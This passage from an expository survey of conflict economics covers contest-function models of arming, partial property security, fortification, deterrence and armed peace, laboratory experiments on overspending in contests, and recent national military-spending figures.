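These examples fit the model, but others do not. European colonial empires, for instance, conquered societies that were less productive than their own. One reason may be that societies that produce goods efficiently can often produce weapons efficiently too. If A in the example were also four times as good at making arms, it would be in the same position as a rival with four times B's resources. B would put everything into arms, and A would expect 153 and B 124. A is poorer in the original example because its advantage applies only to butter.

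Complementary inputs also weaken the result. With the square-root formula, A's fourfold advantage doubles total output but does not change either side's incentive to arm, so the two stay equally powerful. Skaperdas still expects a strong tendency for a side to lose power as it becomes more productive.

In Hausken's model, people can leave their group for another that offers them more. With m = 1, a group that is half as productive as another but equally good at fighting ends up with about 1.4 times as many members. Its members earn the same as those in the more productive group, because they take part of what that group produces. The game is harder to analyse when rivals differ in number, resources and productivity at once, but *A New Approach to Solving Production-Appropriation Games with Many Heterogeneous Players* (2010) proves that it still has exactly one equilibrium.

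### When only part of the output is at risk

So far we have assumed that a rival can seize everything the others produce. In most societies, much of what people make is fairly safe because laws protect it or it is hard to carry away. The contested share, κ, is the fraction of output that rivals can seize and so must fight over or guard. The producer always keeps the rest, 1 − κ.

For n equal rivals with m = 1, one more unit of arms now wins its owner κ × (n − 1)(R − G)/(nG). It also costs one unit of output. The owner would have kept the secure part of that unit, 1 − κ, and one nth of the contested part, so the cost is 1 − κ + κ/n. This is the same as 1 − κ(n − 1)/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

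G/R = κ(n − 1)/n

With two rivals, the share of resources wasted on arms is half the contested share, κ. If everything is at risk, each side spends 50 per cent of its resources on arms, and if a tenth is at risk, each spends 5 per cent. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018) derive the same result in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* and give two reasons why security reduces arming: there is less to win, and each side would have kept more of the output it gives up to arm.

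The proportion is exact only when m is 1. If s stands for κ(n − 1)/n, the general formula for the arms share is ms/(1 − s + ms). For two rivals it gives, in per cent:

| Contested share κ | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 14 | 25 | 40 |
| 100% | 33 | 50 | 67 |

When m is 2, protecting half of all output reduces the waste by only two-fifths. The general formula does not hold if it gives an arms share greater than κ, because a rival could then do better by disarming and losing only the contested part of its output. With two rivals, this can happen only if m is above 2.

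Partial security also weakens the paradox of power. If A has 120, B has 80 and half of all output is safe, each side puts 25 into arms. A produces 95 and B produces 55. Each keeps half of its own output and they split the rest equally, so A ends up with 85 and B with 65. Both are better off than under complete insecurity, where each had 50, but A gains more.

The contested share lets the model apply to countries that spend a few per cent of their income on armies and police, rather than half. But the formula leaves out the cost of the courts and officials who keep κ low, and it takes both κ and the rivals' resources as given. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model of economic growth by Francisco Gonzalez in which people are sometimes worse off when property is moderately secure than when it is very insecure. They conclude that reformers should be careful about making property more secure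 in small steps.

### Walls and swords

In these models, the same arms serve for attack and defence, but some real defences, such as castle walls, cannot be used to seize anything. In 1995 Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim published a model in which rivals choose offensive weapons and fortifications separately. They asked whether one side could build enough defences to make it pointless for the other to arm for attack.

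A simplified version has one owner, with output worth 100, and one possible raider. The owner first builds a fort of strength H, and the raider then chooses the size of its force, G. The odds follow the formula with a built-in advantage, in which φ is the defender's chance of success against an equal force. With m = 1, the owner keeps a share φH/(φH + (1 − φ)G) of the output.

If φ is 0.8 and the fort has a strength of 25, the first unit of force wins the raider output worth 1, which is what it costs. Further units win less, so the raider doesn't attack. The owner has spent 25 and keeps 75. If φ is 0.5, a fort strong enough to deter every attack would cost the full 100, so the owner does better with a fort of 25. The raider then attacks with a force of 25 and takes half the output, which leaves the owner with 25 after paying for the fort. Deterring the raider altogether is the owner's best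 policy only if φ is at least two-thirds.

Offensive arms can therefore disappear even when nobody enforces property rights, if defence has a large enough advantage and the owner can build before the raider arms. Neither condition held in the basic model, where both sides chose their arms at the same time and neither had an advantage. If a raid destroys part of the loot, a smaller fort is enough to deter the raider, who has less to gain. With half the loot destroyed and φ at 0.8, the owner needs a fort of 12.5. An observer would see no raids and might conclude that property was secure, although the owner had used an eighth of its output to secure it.

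### How long anarchy can last

In the basic model, a side that loses one year has its full resources again the next. In many conflicts, though, the rivals fight over the resources themselves, such as land, so a side that loses has less to fight with later. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studies rivals who divide their efforts between using the resources they hold and fighting for more. He argues that this kind of anarchy can be a stable order, in which each side holds on to its territory, but only if decisiveness is low and incomes stay above the minimum that the rivals need to survive.

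A calculation shows why decisiveness matters. Two groups hold 60 and 40 per cent of the land, and each puts half its resources into fighting, so the larger group starts with 1.5 times the arms of the smaller. The land is then divided in the ratio of their arms raised to the power m, and the process repeats every year. The table gives the larger group's percentage share of the land.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
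|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 53 | 51 |
| m = 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| m = 2 | 60 | 69 | 84 | 96 |

If m is below 1, the larger group's lead shrinks and both groups survive. If m is above 1, the winner uses its gains to win even more, until one group holds nearly everything. This limit on m is much stricter than in the basic model, which has an equilibrium at any m.

The condition on incomes limits how many rivals there can be. In the basic model with m = 1 and resources of 100 each, each of n rivals ends up with 100/n. If each needs 15 to survive, six can coexist on about 17 each, but seven would have only about 14 each.

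When the conditions fail, Hirshleifer expects anarchy to break down into either a formless state he called "amorphy" or an organised system such as a hierarchy. Skaperdas suggests that military technology may affect the size of states in this way. He considers the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War more decisive than the feudal levies of medieval Europe. Hwang's estimate of 0.7 for seventeenth-century battles would still be low enough for several powers to survive side by side, while his estimate of 3.4 for the Second World War would not. The comparison is only suggestive, because a single battle rarely decides how much territory a state has left to fight with.

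Hirshleifer treated each rival as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, finds that the result reverses if the rivals are groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to others. Members then contribute less to the fighting, so a mixture of production and fighting can last even when m is well above 1. As m rises, the mixture becomes easier to upset and fewer groups can survive. Real states use conscription and taxes to make their members contribute, so they probably lie between the two models.

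A hierarchy does not necessarily end the waste. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that a ruler with a monopoly of force can suppress fighting among the subjects, but will often fight neighbouring rulers. The subjects may also revolt. In a model by Grossman that Caruso describes, a ruler taxes peasants, who divide their time between farming, soldiering and insurrection. Higher taxes make them work less and rebel more. Even if nobody rebels, the ruler has to pay for soldiers and keep taxes low enough to prevent an uprising.

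### Lost investment and innovation

The models above show how people divide one year's resources between guns and butter, but not how insecurity affects what they will have in later years. Suppose A and B both have resources of 100 and equal productivity, with m = 1, so that each ends up with 50. A then discovers a method that makes it four times as productive at no cost. As in the earlier example, A's income rises to 83 and B's to 167, so A gains 33 from its own invention and B gains 117. If the method had cost A 40 units of output to develop, A would not have developed it, although with secure property the method would have raised its income by 300.

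Part of this loss of incentive is theft, since B takes some of what the invention produces. The rest comes from how both sides change their arming in response. B arms more because there is more to win, and A arms less because its time has become more valuable for production. In the example, A still benefits from a free invention, but Gonzalez found conditions in which a rival would be better off refusing one, because the loss of power outweighs the gain in output.

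Skaperdas and Vaidya suggest that this may help explain why some useful inventions spread so slowly. They note that the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD, did not come into general use until the eleventh. This is weak evidence for the model, because the delay could have other causes, such as cheap labour or a lack of suitable rivers. A better test would compare places that had similar costs and conditions but differed in how secure property was.

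Insecurity also affects what people invest in. Fortresses and siege engines last for years, like ploughs and workshops, but they only protect or capture what others produce. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think that for much of the time since farming began, there may have been more of this appropriative capital than productive capital, and that it was technically more advanced. Many castles were more sophisticated than any civilian building, and no civilian organisation was as well run as a standing army. They also suggest that differences in security could explain why capital often moves from poor countries to rich ones, even though it is scarcer in poor countries and should earn more there.

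Such losses can eventually exceed the cost of the arms themselves. A country that spends 5 per cent of its resources on arms every year, but grows as fast as it would have without them, stays 5 per cent behind. If insecurity also lowers its annual growth from 2 per cent to 1.5, its output after fifty years will be 22 per cent lower for that reason alone.

Gregory Hess tried to estimate how much people lose from conflict of all kinds through its effects on their consumption. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report his results for 147 countries between 1960 and 1992. The average loss was equivalent to 8 per cent of consumption. The loss was 3.2 per cent in the United States, 40.5 per cent in Angola and 65 per cent in Iraq. These figures combine the effects of arming, destruction and lost growth.

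## Arming without fighting: settlement, deterrence and war

Part of the loss in Hess's estimates comes from fighting, which rivals can avoid by agreeing on how to divide what they dispute. Whether this also saves them the cost of arms depends on how they divide it.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas study a two-stage game. First, both sides choose their arms at the same time. Then each sees what the other has, and they negotiate. If they agree, each takes its share. If either refuses, they fight, and the winner takes whatever survives the war. No court enforces the agreement, but neither side will accept less than it could expect from fighting. The result is an armed peace, in which the two sides settle without fighting and each side's share depends on the arms it keeps.

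Once both sides are armed, they have good reasons to settle. War destroys things, and most people would rather not gamble with their lives and livelihoods. Dividing the disputed resources can also produce more than giving them all to one side. Suppose two groups of 50 workers dispute 100 fields, and each group's output is the square root of the product of its fields and workers. If they divide the fields equally, each group produces 50. If they fight for all of them, the winner produces 71 and the loser nothing, so with even odds each expects about 35, even if the war damages nothing.

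### Two ways to divide the output

In a guns-versus-butter model with m = 1, two rivals each have resources of 100, and a fraction q of output survives a war. If q is 0.6 and both expect to fight, destruction reduces the value of winning and the value of the output given up for arms in the same proportion, so each still puts 50 into arms, as it would if war destroyed nothing. Together the rivals produce 100, the war leaves 60, and each expects 30.

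Now suppose the sides expect to divide the output according to their chances of winning a war, so that a side with a 60 per cent chance gets 60 per cent. An extra unit of arms then raises a side's share by as much as it would have raised its chance of victory, so each side still puts 50 into arms and ends up with 50. The settlement saves the 40 that the war would have destroyed but does not reduce arming.

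Under a different rule, each side first gets what it could expect from a war, and the two then split equally what they save by not fighting. Economists call this splitting the surplus. A side with a chance p of winning gets this share of the output:

share = q × p + (1 − q)/2

With q = 0.6, raising the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent raises the share by only 6 percentage points instead of 10. Arms bring a smaller reward, so each side buys fewer of them:

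G = qmR/(qm + 1)

The table shows the results for each side when m is 1.

| Output that a war would destroy | Income if they fight | Income if they divide by chances of winning | Arms if they split the surplus | Income if they split the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 50 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| 40% | 30 | 50 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 10 | 50 | 16.7 | 83.3 |

The more destructive a war would be, the less these rivals arm, but the reduction is modest unless war would be very destructive. If war would destroy a tenth of output, they still put nearly half their resources into arms.

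Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that the gain from settling rather than fighting rises with decisiveness, but their formula for this gain compares the two settlements with each other rather than with war. With q = 0.6, as decisiveness (m) rises from 0.5 to 2, each side's gain over war falls from 37 to 25, because rivals arm more heavily when weapons are more decisive, even if they settle.

Standard bargaining theory predicts that two equally placed negotiators will split the surplus. Nejat Anbarci, Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos compared this rule with two others and found that rivals arm more when a rule depends more on what each could get by fighting. Splitting the surplus led to the most arming, and an "equal sacrifice" rule, which also considers the most that each side could hope for, led to the least. The rules made little difference to the rivals' relative bargaining positions.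 Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that a norm against threats can leave both sides better off even where no authority enforces it, although they expect guns to remain as a last resort.

### When rivals can do without arms

Both sides would do better still if they kept no arms, provided neither was tempted to attack. In the example with q = 0.6, 60 per cent of the combined output of 200 survives a war. An attacker who met no resistance would take all of that, or 120, compared with 100 in peace. Unarmed peace would last only if a war destroyed at least half of the output.

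In *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that the outcome of such agreements depends on how destructive war is, how secure output is and how unequal the two sides are at the start. A simple calculation shows why security and equality matter. If two rivals each have 100 and can seize only a tenth of each other's output, an attacker ends up with at most 110 before war damage. If the war damages everything, destruction of a little over 9 per cent is enough to protect an unarmed neighbour. If instead all output can be seized and one side has 140 and the other 60, the poorer side will attack unless war would destroy at least 70 per cent of the total.

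### Why well-informed rivals may still fight

Wars are costly, yet they recur. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon called this the central puzzle about war. One common explanation is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does. Each gains by appearing tougher than it is, so neither can trust the other's claims, and fighting may be the only convincing proof of strength.

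Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that rivals may fight even if they know everything about each other. This is because a settlement divides only what is in dispute now, and the rivals will have to arm again before the next one. Victory can remove the opponent, so the winner no longer needs to arm.

Suppose m = 1, a prize of 100 arrives this year and another next year, and a war this year would destroy 15 per cent of both. The winner of a war takes what is left of both prizes and needs no arms next year. If the rivals settle this year, they face each other again next year, when each spends about 21 on arms and receives half the prize, which leaves it with about 29.

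This year's arms are already paid for and equal. If the rivals care as much about next year as about this one, each compares:

- **Settling:** 50 this year and 28.75 next year, or 78.75 in total.
- **Fighting:** an even chance of 85 this year and 85 next year, which is worth 85.

Both prefer to fight. They could not avoid war by dividing this year's prize differently, because peace is worth 157.5 to them together and war is worth 170. A binding promise to stay unarmed next year would prevent war by raising the value of peace to 200, but nobody can enforce such a promise.

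The result changes if the two sides care less about the future. If next year counts only a fifth as much as this year, settling is worth 55.75 to each side and fighting is worth 51, so they settle. Game theorists call the importance of later encounters for present choices the shadow of the future. Here a longer shadow encourages war, although people often expect it to encourage cooperation.

The rivals fight when q is greater than (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δm/2), where δ is the weight they give to next year. The table shows how much destruction they will accept, as a percentage of the prizes.

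| Weight on next year, δ | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 |

Higher decisiveness also favours war, because armed peace then uses up more resources. A longer rivalry favours war too. If the two sides faced each other every year forever, armed each year as they do in the second year here, and gave all years almost equal weight, they would fight whenever war destroyed less than a third of the prizes.

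The war still leaves both sides far worse off than unarmed peace. If both expect it, each spends 42.5 on arms in the first year, because a single victory decides who gets both prizes. Together they spend 85 and destroy 30, so they lose 115 of the 200 they could have shared.

Fighting is attractive here because the loser disappears and no other rival takes its place. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that in some richer models fighting is attractive even if the loser survives, as long as it is much weaker in the second year. But a victor that faces an insurgency or a third power will go on paying for arms, so it gains less from war.

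Trade can also make eliminating a rival less attractive. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, study this choice in a dynamic setting. In the example above, if war ended all trade between the two sides, they would settle as long as each earned a little over 3 a year from that trade.

### Arms that make peace less attractive

Deterrence is expensive even when it works, and the expense makes deterrence harder. This feedback is central to the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), in which two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms deter attacks, can be used to conquer territory, and influence how the states resolve other disputes. Both states would gain by limiting this competition, but if they cut their arms too far, one of them will prefer to attack, a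 limit Fearon calls the war constraint.

A simplified version shows how the constraint works. Two states each have an income of 100 a year. After the costs of war, the winner would have 150 a year, its own 100 plus 50 from the conquered territory. An attacker needs four times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning. Both states are so patient that losing one year's income hardly matters to them, so a state planning an attack would spend its whole income on arms for a year.

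If both states normally keep arms of 25, an attacker with arms of 100 faces arms of 25 and has an even chance of winning 150 a year, which is worth 75 on average. Peace is also worth 75 to each state, its income minus the cost of its arms, so arms of 25 are just enough to deter an attack.

If peace were worth the full 100, half as much spending on arms, 12.5 a year, would be enough to deter an attack. An attack against those arms would succeed two-thirds of the time and be worth exactly 100, no more than peace. But a state that spends 12.5 a year on its own arms gets only 87.5 from peace, so it would rather attack. Both states therefore have to arm more, which makes peace even less attractive. This continues until each spends 25.

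The next table shows the arms each state needs for deterrence. Since incomes are 100, the figures are also the military burden, or military spending as a percentage of national output.

| Attacker's arms needed for an even chance | Conquest worth 20 a year | Conquest worth 50 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the defender's | 2 | 6 |
| 5 times | 5 | 16 |
| 4 times | 7 | 25 |
| 3 times | 12 | no amount is enough |
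| 2 times | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

Military burdens should therefore be higher where territory is more valuable, war causes smaller losses or attack is easier. If the losses from war exceed the gains from even a certain victory, the states need no arms to deter each other. Nuclear weapons may have this effect if both sides could retaliate after an attack.

A state's burden should also depend on what its neighbour wants. In a correction to the paper, Fearon states that when one state values territory more, the other state's arms tend to increase. He compares this with the political scientist David Lake's description of democracies as "powerful pacifists", which have strong armies but little interest in conquest. Similarly, in his earlier model of accumulating arms, a state that wants only security is more heavily armed on average than a greedy rival, because the greedy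 state has no use for an army that cannot win.

In Fearon's model, states can know each other's aims perfectly and still waste a large part of their income on arms, a loss he calls the costs of anarchy. In the usual account of the security dilemma, peaceful states arm because each is unsure whether the other is peaceful. Fearon's idea is hard to test because researchers often infer how much a government wants territory from the arms they are trying to explain.

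### Can an advantage for the attacker help?

Many scholars of international relations argue that offensive advantage makes everyone worse off. It tempts greedy states to attack and gives peaceful states a reason to strike first, since each would rather attack than be caught defending. In the previous table, the states need more arms as attack becomes easier, which partly supports this view.

But the table also shows that when conquest is worth 50 a year, deterrence fails once an attacker needs less than about 3.7 times the defender's arms. Just before that point, each state spends 37 on arms, leaving them a combined 127 a year. After a war, the winner has 150 a year and no enemy to arm against.

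Trager, Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe extended Fearon's model and concluded that states' welfare can be U-shaped. It is highest when defence has a large advantage, falls as easier attack makes deterrence more expensive, and rises again when attackers have a large advantage. The rise has two causes, both of which apply only once the states are at war.

The first is that extra arms matter less when the outcome depends mainly on who attacks. Let φ be an attacker's chance of beating an equally armed defender. With m = 1 and a prize of 100, each side in a war spends φ(1 − φ) × 100 on arms. This is 25 when neither side has an advantage (φ = 0.5), 19 when φ is 0.75 and 9 when φ is 0.9. A defensive advantage reduces spending in the same way.

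The second cause is that wars are shorter. Trager and his co-authors treat a war as a series of operations, each ending in a decisive victory or a stalemate. They assume that the chance of a decisive victory equals φ, so a war takes 1/φ operations on average: ten when φ is 0.1, two when it is 0.5 and about 1.1 when it is 0.9. (One of their equations inverts the cost of war, but their argument uses the correct version.) They therefore assume, rather than derive, that wars are quick when attackers have the advantage, although many earlier scholars have argued for this.

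Two of Napoleon's campaigns illustrate both causes, though they are too few to test them. In 1805 he marched on Austria with 210,000 men, whom he could feed from the rich farmland along the way, and occupied Vienna in a little over two months. For the invasion of Russia in 1812, where distance and poor land favoured the defender, he spent half a year assembling 685,000 men and lost most of them.

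The rise in welfare also depends on how one measures it. Trager and his co-authors add up the two states' payoffs, and the loser's payoff after the war is zero. They count what the winner gains by ruling the conquered territory, but not how the people living there fare. Since the winner of their two-state war has no rivals left, it never needs to arm again.

One of their own examples shows how fragile that last assumption is. In sixteenth-century Japan, standing armies and siege cannon helped three successive warlords unite a country that had been at war with itself for over a century. But the second, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, was left with a huge, idle army, and in 1592 he sent it to invade Korea. The war lasted six years and killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Japan later had a long internal peace, but unification had first turned a contest among warlords into one among states.

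Trager and his co-authors also urge caution. Governments have often overestimated the advantage of attacking, as Germany and France did in 1914, and several of the bloodiest wars in history began as attempts at a quick victory. A peaceful federation would end the arms costs without a war, but its members would need to trust one another to honour it.

### Doves, hawks and deterrents

In Fearon's 2018 model, two equal states can settle on just enough arms to deter attack. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. In its model, two countries choose their arms at the same time in each period, see each other's choices and then decide whether to attack. Arms do not carry over from one period to the next, so the choice is like deciding how many soldiers to employ each year.

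If war is extremely costly, neither country ever attacks. If it costs very little, even evenly matched countries fight at once to avoid paying for future arms. Between these extremes, lasting peace is almost never an equilibrium. Suppose both countries kept the same arms and never fought. Either could then save money by keeping slightly fewer, since a small advantage would not make a costly war worthwhile for the other. But if both keep cutting, one will eventually do better by arming heavily and attacking.

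The countries therefore choose at random among at least three types of armament level. Doves arm lightly and risk an attack, hawks arm heavily and attack doves, and deterrents arm enough to discourage hawks but do not attack doves. No type can last alone. Among deterrents, a country does best to save money as a dove. Among doves it does best as a hawk, and among hawks it does best as a deterrent. War breaks out when a hawk meets a dove, which may happen in the first year or only after a long peace.

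Making arms more effective or cheaper reduces the chance of war in this model, because countries more often choose levels of arms that offset each other. The countries may still be worse off, since they may spend more on arms.

Jackson and Morelli also let the countries sign a binding settlement with some probability after they have armed. A higher probability makes peace more likely, but it also widens the difference between hawks and doves and raises the danger of war when no settlement is available. Countries may also arm more to improve their bargaining position, which can cancel the benefit of negotiating. Data on states from 1816 to 2000 match the predictions that peace becomes more common while potential disputes and differences in armament increase. But nobody observes the probability of settlement directly, and the number and size of states also changed greatly over that period.

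The models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about what each country knows and can do when it chooses its arms. Peace lasts in Robert Powell's 1993 model, in which countries take turns, so each chooses its arms knowing that the other can respond before it can change them again. In Fearon's 2018 model, a country that reduced its arms would lose ground in disputes over other issues, which helps to prevent the gradual cuts that undermine peace in Jackson and Morelli's model.

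### What repeated encounters can and cannot sustain

Suppose the two states in the oilfield example at the start play that game every year. They agree to stay unarmed, and each will arm forever if the other breaks the agreement. A state that keeps the agreement gets 50 every year. One that breaks it gets 75 this year and 25 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is better if the state values each year at least half as much as the year before. If the other side takes two years to notice a breach, the state has to value each year at least 71 per cent as much.

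Here peace does become easier to sustain when states care more about the future, because the victim of a breach survives to punish it. If a state that armed alone could take the oilfield permanently, it would get 75 in the first year and 100 in every later year, which is better than 50 a year however much it cared about the future.

Garfinkel found in 1990 that rivals can sustain more cooperation when their resources are higher on average or fluctuate less. In Fearon's earlier model of accumulating arms, rivals that are slow to detect a sudden build-up accumulate more arms before they stop, because each needs a larger reserve against surprise.

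States that deal with each other repeatedly can reduce the arms they keep for bargaining, but not those they need to prevent an attack. Suppose the two states that need arms of 25 for deterrence each keep 35, because the extra 10 helps them in other disputes. An agreement to return to 25 would save each of them 10 a year. If they agreed to keep only 20, peace would be worth 80 a year to each state, but attacking would be worth 83.

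## What laboratory contests and military budgets show

The models assume that rivals work out their best responses and act on them. Experimenters can test this with volunteers and small sums of money. They choose the prize, the number of rivals and the contest success function, so they know the equilibrium. Outside the laboratory nobody knows these quantities, but most governments publish what they spend on arms.

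### Overspending on a fixed prize

Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first experiment of this kind in 1989. Pairs of subjects competed for $8 by buying chances of winning, as in a raffle (m = 1), and the pairs changed from round to round. In equilibrium each subject would have spent $2.00. On average they spent $2.24, or 12 per cent more.

Later experiments mostly found a larger excess. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of such contests between equal rivals. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72 per cent. At that rate, two rivals together spend 86 per cent of the prize's value instead of 50, and four spend 129 per cent instead of 75. In several studies the subjects lost money on average, although they could have avoided this by spending nothing.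 Sylwestrzak (2025), in *Overbidding in contests*, still describes overspending as widespread.

The excess tends to grow with the number of rivals. One experiment in Sheremeta's review, by Wooyoung Lim, Alexander Matros and Theodore Turocy, offered a prize of 1,000 in experimental currency to groups of different sizes:

| Rivals | Equilibrium spending per rival | Actual spending per rival | Equilibrium dissipation ratio | Actual dissipation ratio |
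|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 188 | 302 | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 0.89 | 2.93 |

Subjects spent about the same whether they faced one opponent or eight. When m is 1, the spending that maximizes expected earnings is never more than a quarter of the prize, here 250, whatever the opponents spend, so wrong guesses about the opponents cannot explain these averages.

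People also overspend in all-pay auctions, but they come much closer to equilibrium in rank-order tournaments. In these tournaments, which economists use to study promotion at work, luck adds to effort instead of multiplying it. The 72 per cent figure therefore describes one type of contest, not human competitiveness in general.

### Why people overspend

Some of the excess probably comes from mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium is to spend 22.5 each. Some subjects could spend up to 60 and others up to 40. They spent an average of 29.3 and 21.0 respectively, close to the 30 and 20 expected if they had all picked amounts at random. The lower limit therefore removed the overspending, even though it was well above the equilibrium amount.

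Sheremeta uses the same reasoning to explain the two studies that found no significant overspending, since both gave subjects small budgets relative to the prize. The explanation fits one study, where subjects spent 9.4, close to the 10 that random choices would have averaged and well below the equilibrium of 13.5. It fits the other less well, because subjects spent 8.1, almost exactly the equilibrium of 8, while random choices would have averaged 12. People with larger budgets may also simply be more willing to spend.

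Mistakes in these contests reduce expected earnings only slightly and are hard to notice. If the other three subjects each spend 22.5 on the prize of 120, a subject who also spends 22.5 expects to earn 7.5, while one who spends 45 still expects to earn 3. In any single round, chance hides this difference.

Many people also enjoy winning. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta offered the subjects a contest for a prize of zero, and more than 40 per cent bid. Those who bid more for the zero prize had also tended to spend more on the real one. If winning is worth an extra w, each rival competes as if the prize were V + w, so this motive alone would explain a 72 per cent excess only if the pleasure of winning were worth 72 per cent of the prize money. Some of those who bid for the zero prize may have misunderstood the game, or assumed that the experimenter wanted them to bid.

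Other subjects care about doing better than their opponents, which increases spending as it does in the evolutionary models of contests. In one experiment, Shakun Mago, Anya Savikhin and Sheremeta classified 67 per cent of subjects as status-seekers in this sense.

Another proposed explanation is that people overrate small chances and underrate large ones. With fifteen contestants, this predicts slight overspending, at 7 per cent of the prize each instead of 6. With two, it predicts 13 per cent each instead of 25, but experimenters observe overspending. Aversion to risk and aversion to losses also lower spending, so neither can explain the excess. Both help to explain why people in identical positions spend such different amounts.

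Small changes to the rules reduce overspending. Subjects spend less if they earned their budget rather than received it from the experimenter. They also spend less if each receives a share of the prize proportional to their spending, which removes the luck and the thrill of winning, or if they play against a computer whose moves they know in advance. When two contestants can talk, they usually agree to spend almost nothing. Many pairs accept a coin toss instead of competing, even when one side is stronger or the result is not binding.

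These findings make it risky to add 72 per cent to a forecast for governments or firms. Both have to raise the money they spend, and they often spend it over many years and with expert advice, which should reduce mistakes. But status and the wish to win may matter to them at least as much as to students.

### Guns and butter in the laboratory

Subjects stay closer to the equilibrium when they can also produce something. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998), 279 subjects played the standard guns-versus-butter game in pairs, across 24 experiments. Their choices were much closer to the equilibrium than to full cooperation, but they typically fought a little less than the model predicts. This gap was larger when the same two people met in every round, and it had grown by the sixteenth round, which suggests that some pairs were learning to cooperate.

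The experiments also supported the paradox of power. Under some rules for dividing income, the poorer member of a pair caught up with the richer one, as in Hirshleifer's model. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) add in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side gains ground only if decisiveness is high enough.

*An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton, 1997) tested a model by Grossman and Kim in which the amount of predation depends on how effective attack is relative to defence. As attack becomes more effective, the model predicts no predation, then full predation, then partial predation. The subjects' choices moved clearly towards these predictions over eight periods, mostly in the first few.

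Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, studied larger groups, of ten students each. In each of 30 rounds, the students chose whether to be producers or predators. The instructions called producers "Type B" and predators "Type A" to avoid suggesting that either choice was wrong. Producers divided their time between production and defence, while predators spent all of theirs on taking. Duffy and Kim made predation so effective that in equilibrium seven of the ten would be predators and the other three would spend 70 per cent of their time on defence. The group would produce only 9 per cent of what it could produce in complete safety. Each predator would earn 60 cents a round and each producer 41 cents, compared with $6 each if everyone produced and nobody needed defence.

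In other sessions an eleventh student acted as a government, which earned the same as a producer and decided how much time all producers had to spend on defence. The best choice was 80 per cent, just enough to make predation unprofitable. Everyone would then produce and earn $1.20 a round. By the last ten rounds, the groups with a government were very close to this prediction:

| Last ten rounds | Predators out of ten | Producers' time spent on defence |
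|---|---|---|
| No government, equilibrium | 7 | 70% |
| No government, actual | slightly above 7 | 56% |
| Government, equilibrium | 0 | 80% |
| Government, actual | 0.6 | 79% |

Without a government, producers defended themselves too little and so attracted too many predators. In two rounds, everyone in one group chose predation, so nobody produced or earned anything, which is a case of Hirshleifer's "amorphy". Yet subjects without a government earned an average of $28.60 over the session, compared with about $21 under equilibrium play, because they spent less time on defence and more on production.

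With a government they earned more, $34.95, but even in equilibrium four-fifths of the group's time went into defence. After finding that 80 per cent worked, all three students who played the government tried at some point to cut defence to 70 per cent, without much success. Duffy and Kim designed the experiment so that the ruler could earn money only by serving the producers, whereas real rulers have other options. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), subjects had to organise their own protection, and those who could form groups and pool their resources did not cooperate more than those who could not.

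Other experiments test the models of armed peace. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found that subjects chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important, as the theory predicts when a victory improves the winner's later position. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that subjects put much less effort into appropriation when they met repeatedly. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after heavy fighting at the start, but their members first had to show that they wanted peace by making themselves vulnerable. The two results are compatible because a longer future encourages war only when victory can bring a lasting advantage.

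Players in laboratory contests can keep the peace and still spend heavily on arms. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), two players earned money over several rounds and could buy weapons, and the better-armed player could pay to destroy nearly all of the other's earning power. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players made an attack less likely but did not necessarily prevent a costly arms race.

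### What countries spend on arms

In the simplest guns-versus-butter model, two equal rivals put 33 per cent of their resources into arms if m is 0.5 and 50 per cent if m is 1. Real military burdens are far lower. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, or $352 per person. This was the highest total SIPRI has recorded, but it was only 2.5 per cent of world output, and the model's shares are 13 to 20 times higher.

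The table shows military spending as a percentage of GDP in some of the 40 countries that spend the most:

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Japan | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| China | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Germany | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| United States | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| Russia | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Israel | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Algeria | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Ukraine | 3.7 | 40 |
| World | 2.2 | 2.5 |

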